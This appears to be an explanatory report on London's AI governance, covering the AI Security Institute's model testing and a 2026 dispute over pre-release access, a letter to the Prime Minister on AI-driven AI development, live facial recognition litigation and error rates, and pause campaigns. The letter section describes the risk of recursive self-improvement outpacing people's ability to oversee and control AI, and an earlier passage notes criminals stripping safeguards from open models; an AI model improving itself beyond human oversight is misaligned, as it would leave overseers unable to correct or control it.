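AISI can study open-weight models without a company's permission because anyone can download them. It compared the cyber skills of two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with those of closed models, which users can access only through the developer. The open models performed about as well as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

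That gap matters to anyone defending a computer network. Suppose a closed model released in January can find a certain kind of software flaw. Its developer can watch for misuse and block suspicious accounts. At the 2025 pace, an open model with similar skill would follow between July and November; at the newer pace, between May and August. Criminals could then run the open model on their own machines and remove its safeguards. The size of the change is uncertain because the two ranges overlap and the newer one is based on two models, but defenders would be unwise to plan on having more than a few months.

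### The access dispute of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a group of American organisations and did not give it to AISI. On 22 September it launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

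The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A US official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that the policy applied "because they're American companies". Anthropic appeared to comply. It said it was working with the US government to widen access to Mythos 5.1, and de Zoete acknowledged that AISI did not have the model. OpenAI declined to comment, so there is less evidence of what it did.

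On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's report, the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied privately for the change, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). The interruption probably lasted longer than 17 days, because Anthropic had held back Mythos 5.1 before the request became public. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the reversal (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026).

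Until then, the obvious weakness of voluntary testing had been that a company might lose interest in it. Then a foreign government intervened, and neither AISI's reputation nor its relations with the companies protected its access. Britain regained access through diplomacy, but no guarantee against another request appears in the published accounts. A company's London offices would not protect that access either, because the American official's reasoning depended on who owned the companies. It could apply equally to Google DeepMind, which Butcher lists among the companies whose unreleased models AISI could see again after the reversal.

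AISI could still test Opus 5.5 and the GPT-6 models as an ordinary customer once they were on sale. But it lost the chance to report problems in time for the companies to fix them before release, and it may also have lost access to versions without safeguards.

### Whether AISI should have legal powers

Supporters of legal powers argue that a public safety check should not depend on a company's goodwill. A law could require any company that sells a frontier model in Britain to submit it to AISI some weeks before release, which would guarantee a minimum time for testing and prevent companies from opting out. In a December 2025 Commons debate, published as Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025), one speaker called for a stronger statutory remit for AISI alongside a comprehensive AI bill.

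Testing without the power to act on the results also has limits. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a speech in the Commons, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained that AISI's work before release had not stopped the chatbot Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images. A power to see models would not have prevented that unless someone also had the power to block a release or order changes, and a remit that covered this kind of harm.

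A British law would have only partly solved the problem in September 2026. Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only in the United States, so a rule about products sold in Britain would not have applied to it. For Opus 5.5, such a rule could have created a British legal duty that conflicted with an American request, and Anthropic might have responded by launching later in Britain. The law would have strengthened ministers' negotiating position, but British users might have had to wait longer for new models.

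The case against giving AISI regulatory powers is that its usefulness depends on trust. Companies may show more to researchers who cannot fine them, including early results and embarrassing failures. A regulator must also give formal reasons, hear appeals and defend its decisions in court, which could take up the time of the scientists AISI struggles to hire. When a peer asked about binding regulatory functions in October 2025, Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government, described AISI's job as scientific research, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

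The autumn dispute weakens the argument from trust, because at least one company withheld a model even though the companies seem to have trusted AISI throughout. But this does not mean that AISI itself should become the regulator. Parliament could give a minister or a separate body the power to demand access and leave AISI to do the tests. Companies might still be more guarded if test results could lead to penalties, but AISI's researchers would not have to handle enforcement.

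Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make AISI less dependent on early access. They want it to help British testing firms become trusted suppliers, set requirements for evaluating AI in critical infrastructure, and develop research on verifying what AI agents do. This would keep AISI useful during another dispute with Washington, but it would not replace what AISI learns from unreleased models, which is the evidence ministers most need to judge how fast AI is advancing.

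### The letter on AI that builds AI

On 29 November 2026, de Zoete and Burnikell wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about companies using AI to develop their next models. With the letter, the AI Security Institute published an explainer, *Technical primer*, which describes AI agents that write code, repair research infrastructure and run experiments, while people still set priorities and judge the results. Better AI can do more research, which can produce better AI. If the whole cycle ran without human help, it would be "recursive self-improvement".

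De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that there was evidence this use of AI was already speeding up development. They believed that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but were "highly uncertain" about this, according to Self (2026), in *Burnham*. They saw no reliable evidence that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems. They warned that clear signs of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it was under way.

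Evidence of faster development is compatible with Google's October conclusion that its research was not yet much faster from end to end. Faster coding may shorten some stages of a project while a lack of people or computing power still delays others. AISI's primer also allows that progress could slow. For policy, the disagreement that matters is over how much evidence a government should wait for, and de Zoete and Burnikell's last warning is a reason to act before the evidence is conclusive.

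Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter and quoted it to a committee of MPs the next day, including the words about uncertainty. His own conclusion, that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point", was firmer. He said he would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact", under which people would keep control of AI, developers would be open about risks and independent experts could check their work. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) adds that AISI will publish details of proposed international standards and that other countries will be able to draw on its expertise.

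The letter makes AISI more prominent as an adviser, which is difficult for a body that relies on the companies' cooperation. The best evidence of self-improving AI would come from inside the companies, long before a model is ready for a pre-deployment test. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluations by AISI, but he did not announce a legal duty to accept them.

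### The Alan Turing Institute

The government founded the Alan Turing Institute in 2015 as a national institute for data science, with headquarters in the British Library near King's Cross. Five universities and the public research funder EPSRC set it up. It was meant to bring together university researchers from across the country to work on problems in areas such as health, the environment and defence, and it added AI to its remit in 2017. It does not build frontier models and, unlike AISI, it has no role in testing them before release.

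By late 2024 many of the institute's staff had lost confidence in its leadership. More than 90 signed a letter to the trustees that December, during a restructuring that closed projects and cut jobs. In July 2025 Kyle wrote to the chair, Doug Gurr, that the institute should put defence and national security first and change its leadership accordingly. He indicated that its long-term funding could depend on this. The institute could not easily refuse because it relied heavily on a five-year public grant of £100 million, awarded in 2024.

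In August a group of staff complained to the Charity Commission that the institute was at risk of collapse and that its trustees had failed in their duties. The chief executive, Jean Innes, announced in September that she would leave. Gurr then promised more work on defence, national security and protection against cyber attacks, while keeping programmes in health and the environment. The next chief executive, George Williamson, came from a government centre that develops technology for national security, which fits the direction Kyle had asked for.

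Defenders of the change could reasonably argue that a publicly funded institute should serve national priorities, and that the Turing had spread its money over too many small projects. But staff had complained about management well before Kyle's letter, and a new research focus does not address those complaints. A minister could redirect the Turing through its funding even though it was a charity with its own trustees. AISI has fewer formal protections because it is part of a government department.

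### Contractors, think tanks and London Tech Week

Private firms do some of the evaluation work. Faculty, a London company founded in 2014, has tested models for AISI and also sells AI services to government departments and businesses. It has resold OpenAI's models, so it can have a commercial interest in the success of the technology it evaluates. In January 2026, the consulting company Accenture agreed to buy Faculty.

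Ministers and companies also meet at London Tech Week, an industry event held each June. Governments use it to launch technology policies. In 2025 Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, announced £1 billion there to expand Britain's public computing power for AI.

Three London think tanks give ministers very different advice. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which the Nuffield Foundation set up in 2018 and mainly funds, wants laws that give regulators real power over AI companies. In comments to PoliticsHome in 2024, its associate director Michael Birtwistle warned against "waiting for companies to stop cooperating" before legislating. The September dispute supported his concern about relying on goodwill, though the pressure came from Washington.

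The Centre for Long-Term Resilience concentrates on extreme risks. It has asked the government to set up a system for reporting AI incidents and to prepare emergency powers for serious ones. Its money comes from charitable donors, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and long-standing supporter of AI safety work.

The Tony Blair Institute mainly advocates using AI quickly, especially in public services, and has called for digital identity and better-connected public data, but it also supported a national laboratory for AI safety in 2023. Its largest backer is Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle, who has given or pledged more than £250 million. Oracle sells databases and cloud computing to governments, so it could profit if ministers followed the institute's advice. That is a reason to check the institute's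 estimates of savings carefully, although its case for better public services does not depend on who funds the institute. The Nuffield Foundation has no comparable product to sell, and Tallinn's fund backs people who already share his concern about catastrophe.

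## Disputes in London over patient data, facial recognition and advanced AI

Londoners who object to a use of AI can go to a court or regulator, press an organisation to keep a voluntary promise, or campaign. A court can order an organisation to stop, but only when someone with a right to sue shows that it broke the law. Voluntary promises can cover conduct that no law covers, but nobody can enforce them. Campaigners don't need a law or a promise to point to, but companies and ministers can ignore them.

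### Patient records at the Royal Free

In 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs hospitals in north London, agreed to share the records of about 1.6 million patients with DeepMind, by then a Google subsidiary. The records went back five years and could include HIV tests, overdoses and abortions. They were for an app called Streams, which checked blood tests for signs of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that can be fatal, and alerted a doctor or nurse by phone. Streams applied a standard NHS formula and did not use AI.

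The trust and DeepMind relied on implied consent. Under that principle, a hospital can assume that patients who come for treatment accept that the staff treating them will see their records. But DeepMind used the records to test the app before doctors relied on it, and most of the 1.6 million people would never need treatment for a kidney injury.

In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, found that the trust had broken data protection law. Patients would not have expected their records to be used this way, the trust had not told them enough about it, and it had not justified sharing so many records. Denham did not fine the trust or stop it using Streams. Instead, the trust signed an undertaking to establish a proper legal basis for the project, assess its effect on privacy and commission an audit. Her finding was against only the trust because it was legally responsible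 for deciding how DeepMind used the data.

Andrew Prismall, a former patient, later sued Google and DeepMind for misuse of private information on behalf of all 1.6 million patients. English law allows this kind of claim only if everyone in the group has the same interest in it. Comparing 1.6 million medical histories was impractical, so his lawyers asked for the same basic award for everyone, based on facts common to all the patients. The claim therefore had to succeed even for the patient with the weakest case, who might have visited hospital once for something minor or talked about the visit in public.

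In December 2024 the Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal of the claim because such a patient had no realistic prospect of winning. The judges did not rule that the transfer was lawful. Patients with sensitive records could have sued individually, but few people would risk the cost of a High Court case for a modest award. A regulator had found a breach affecting 1.6 million people, but none received compensation through the courts.

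### How live facial recognition works

The Metropolitan Police (the Met) uses live facial recognition (LFR) to look for people on a watchlist as they walk past a camera. CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy* describes most of the process:

1. Officers load a watchlist of images. In 2026 the Met's lists usually held between 17,000 and 18,500 people.
2. A camera, usually on a police van, films the people passing by, and software finds each face.
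3. The software turns the face into a template, a set of numbers that describes its features.
4. It compares the template with those on the watchlist and scores the similarity. The Met usually sets the threshold for a match at 0.64. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alerts but miss more wanted people.
5. If the score is too low, the system deletes the template immediately and blurs the face on the officers' screen. If the score passes the threshold, an officer looks at the possible match and decides whether to stop the person.

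The officer's check does not always catch a mistake, and it is least useful when two people look alike. In February 2024 the system matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers stopped Thompson near London Bridge, asked him to prove who he was, and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints.

### The High Court challenge

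Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy of September 2024. Their argument had four steps:

1. Scanning people's faces interferes with their rights to private life, free expression and peaceful assembly under the European Convention on Human Rights.
2. Such interference is lawful only if published rules let people foresee how the police will use the power and prevent arbitrary decisions.
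3. The Met's policy leaves officers too much freedom to decide where, why and against whom they use LFR.
4. The policy therefore fails the legal test and breaches those rights.

The Met accepted that LFR interfered with these rights, so the outcome depended on the third step. The claimants relied on a 2020 ruling against South Wales Police, whose rules did not make clear who could go on a watchlist or where officers could use the cameras.

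On 21 April 2026 the High Court rejected the claim. Its summary of the judgment, *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), explains that the policy allows live facial recognition only at crime or missing-person hotspots, in security operations such as those for major events, and where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. The policy also restricts who can go on a watchlist and requires officers to assess whether each use is proportionate.

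The Met identifies hotspots by dividing London into small hexagons and scoring each on three years of crime data, according to the legal academic William Page on the law blog Inforrm. Hexagons in the top 25% for their policing area count as hotspots. The policy also refers to "operational experience", which the claimants called subjective. The judges read this as the force's accumulated knowledge, applied alongside crime data, rather than one officer's hunch.

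The claimants' worry about the extent of the power still has some merit, because the Met ranks hexagons within each policing area, so every area has some hotspots, even where crime is low by London standards. But the court held that a broad power can be lawful if clear rules govern its use. It refused to admit expert reports on how much of London the policy covered because they did not help answer that legal question.

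The claimants did not argue that LFR was unlawful in principle or that its use was disproportionate, and they did not bring a claim under the duty that requires public bodies to consider equality. The court therefore did not decide whether the Met needed to scan so many people, and CMS notes that a properly evidenced discrimination claim might succeed. The judges also declined to rule on whether the Met had reused watchlists. The Met describes its lists as tailored to each operation, but on 6 January 2026 it used a list of 16,843 people in Ilford and one of 16,834 in Harrow, on the other side of London. The similar totals suggest that the lists largely overlapped.

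The Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, said in *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* that the ruling confirmed the force was using LFR "responsibly and with care". His claim goes further than the judgment, which assessed the written policy and not the merits of the technology. Thompson has said he intends to appeal. Unless a higher court overturns the ruling, opponents who want tighter limits will need a different legal claim or a new law. The Home Office closed a consultation on such a law in February 2026.

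### What the error figures mean

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* reports that the cameras scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025 and produced 10 false alerts, about one for every 300,000 faces. Officers did not stop four of the people wrongly flagged, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. Rowley's later figure of 12 false alerts "last year" probably covers a different 12 months.

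That rate describes the risk to someone walking past a camera, but an officer responding to an alert needs to know how often alerts are wrong. The Met's announcement does not give the total number of alerts, but it reports 962 arrests. If each arrest followed a separate correct alert, at most about 1% of alerts were false.

The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) gives more exact figures in a log of each use of the cameras up to 16 October. Its entries add up to about 4.6 million faces, 2,900 alerts and 17 confirmed false alerts. The British Transport Police, a separate force, had much worse results in a trial at London stations, with one false alert and no matches, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

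| Use of LFR | False alerts | False alerts per face | False alerts per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | 10 | 1 in 300,000 | at most 1 in 97 |
| Met, January to mid-October 2026 | 17 | 1 in 270,000 | 1 in 170 |
| British Transport Police trial | 1 | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 1 |

The two rates differ so much because very few passers-by are on a watchlist. The rate per face includes millions of people who never triggered an alert, whom the rate per alert leaves out. The transport police's only alert was wrong, so their error rate was 100% per alert but the lowest in the table per face.

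The share of the Met's alerts that are false is still low, though it could be higher than the table shows. In the 2026 log, the Met classed about 50 alerts as true but unconfirmed. If all of them were wrong, about one alert in 43 would have been false.

Big Brother Watch also objects that most of the people flagged in the Met's annual figures were not wanted for arrest. In the 2026 log, about half of alerts led to an arrest. Many of the other alerts may have been correct, because watchlists include people, such as registered sex offenders, whom officers want to check are complying with court orders.

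Eight of the ten people in the annual count of false alerts were Black, according to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on what share of passers-by were Black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more Black people among the ten about 5% of the time. If a third were, it would do so only about 0.3% of the time. The actual share is hard to establish because the system deletes the data of people who do not match.

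The National Physical Laboratory found the software balanced by ethnicity and gender at the thresholds the Met uses, but its earlier tests found more false matches for Black people at lower settings. Equal accuracy would not settle every complaint about race, because where police use the software also matters. The Met attributes ethnic imbalances in its alerts to the location of crime hotspots. South West Londoner disputes this, reporting that arrests from live facial recognition do not match where offences occur across London.

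### From police vans to fixed and handheld cameras

Police argue that live facial recognition finds wanted people who might otherwise remain free, and that it needs few officers. The Met made more than 2,100 arrests with it between the start of 2024 and April 2026, about a quarter of them for violence against women and girls. From October 2025 to March 2026 it tested cameras on lampposts and other street furniture in Croydon (Metropolitan Police, *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*). More than 470,000 people passed the cameras, which produced one false alert, and officers made 173 arrests, or one for about every 2,700 people.

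The Met also reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the same period a year earlier. At one arrest every 35 minutes, 173 arrests amount to about 100 hours of operation in six months, so the cameras could explain the whole fall only if they also strongly deterred crime while switched off. Comparing Croydon with similar areas that had no cameras would have given better evidence of the technology's effect.

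In June 2026 the Met announced fixed cameras for the West End and Soho by the end of the year (SC Media, *London police to expand live facial recognition use*, 2026). There would be dozens (Foot, *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition*, 2026), and Oxford Street was due to get its cameras in December (Crow's Nest, *Met Police deploys live facial recognition*, 2026). Arrests there may require much more scanning than in Croydon. In 2025, van cameras in Westminster scanned more than a million faces and led to 147 arrests, which is at least 6,800 faces per arrest (Biometric Update, *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*). The High Court had dismissed arguments about permanent cameras as "speculation", so its ruling gives limited guidance on them.

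The Met then began a trial of handheld facial recognition with 100 officers, Big Brother Watch (2026) reported on 20 November. An officer chooses a person, photographs their face and uses the software to identify them. Big Brother Watch objects that people in Britain do not generally have to identify themselves to the police unless they have broken the law. It also found that Black and Asian people accounted for almost a quarter of such scans in South Wales but only 7% of the population. Letting individual officers choose whom to scan gives them the kind of discretion that the High Court said the LFR policy prevented. The April ruling covered only that policy, so it does not settle whether handheld scans are lawful.

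Both sides cite public opinion. The Met's annual figures included a survey in which 85% of respondents backed using LFR to find serious criminals, people wanted by the courts and people at risk. *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) reported that most Londoners had concerns, including about errors, racial bias and privacy. Both findings can be true, since people can want the police to catch violent criminals and still worry about how they do it. Liberty, another civil liberties group, wants the Met to pause its use of LFR until Parliament passes a law. Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, has also called for a pause (London Assembly, *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause*, 2026). Rowley argues that policing will fail if the police are not allowed to use technology to keep pace with criminals (Digital Journal, *London police to extend use of live facial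 recognition, drones*, 2026).

### The Mayor's voluntary charter

In 2021 the Mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, published an Emerging Technology Charter for public bodies and companies that introduce new technology such as drones, sensors or facial recognition into the city's public spaces and services. It has four principles: be open, respect diversity, be trustworthy with people's data, and be sustainable. To be open, an organisation should tell Londoners what a technology does and publish its assessment of the privacy risks.

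The charter is voluntary and does not bind the Met. The Mayor sets the force's budget and priorities, but the commissioner makes operational decisions. The Met publishes its live facial recognition policy and a log of each deployment, which fits the charter's principle of openness, but the 2020 ruling against South Wales Police gave it a stronger reason to set out its rules. There is little public evidence that the charter has changed or stopped any project. It may be more useful to a borough council that is buying sensors and wants questions to ask the supplier.

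In January 2026, Mayor Sadiq Khan warned that AI could cause mass unemployment. He announced a taskforce on AI and the future of work, and free AI training for Londoners. City Hall can help people prepare for changes at work, but it has no general power to stop employers replacing staff with AI.

### Campaigns against advanced AI

Connor Leahy has moved from building AI systems to campaigning for limits on them. He co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that released open language models, and in 2022 co-founded Conjecture, a London start-up that worked on alignment. He later joined the campaign of ControlAI, a non-profit founded by Andrea Miotti, Conjecture's former head of policy. Leahy argues that while companies race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, technical research cannot make it safe in time.

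ControlAI mainly lobbies politicians. By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had signed a statement backing its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. That is a large number for a small organisation, but the signatories have not committed to vote for a particular bill. The AI Security Institute still has no legal power to demand models from companies.

The protest group PauseAI wants an international agreement to stop companies training more powerful models until they can show that the models are safe. It held a small protest in Parliament Square in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley Park summit. In June 2025 about 60 people gathered outside Google DeepMind's offices in King's Cross and staged a mock trial of the company. They accused it of breaking a promise it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to be open about safety testing, because it had released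 Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without a full safety report.

Google had published that report in April, before the protest. In August, 60 parliamentarians signed a letter organised by PauseAI that repeated the complaint. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that outside experts had tested the model. It also said it had given the AI Security Institute the model only after release. The campaign therefore led Google to disclose how it interpreted a voluntary promise, but Google faced no penalty.

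In September 2025 two protesters, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet, went on hunger strike outside DeepMind's London offices. They asked Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if its competitors agreed to do the same. The company replied that safety was a priority but did not make the pledge. Trazzi stopped after about a week and Sheremet after 16 days. At Davos the following January, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it, and he said he thought he would. This was close to what the strikers had wanted, but it committed DeepMind to little, because DeepMind would not have to pause if even one competitor refused.

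The protests grew in 2026. On 28 February a few hundred people marched past the King's Cross offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. PauseAI organised the march with Pull the Plug, a group that wants ordinary citizens to have more say over AI. The marchers' concerns ranged from job losses and low-quality AI content to human extinction. A broad alliance can attract more people, but its members may find it harder to agree on a single demand. A company could, for example, address one group's complaint about jobs without slowing the development of its next model.

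In November, Andy Burnham called for people to keep control of AI, a message close to ControlAI's. His call came a day after a warning from the AI Security Institute, so ControlAI's influence on him is hard to separate from that of his advisers. He did not propose ControlAI's main demand, a law requiring companies to slow down.
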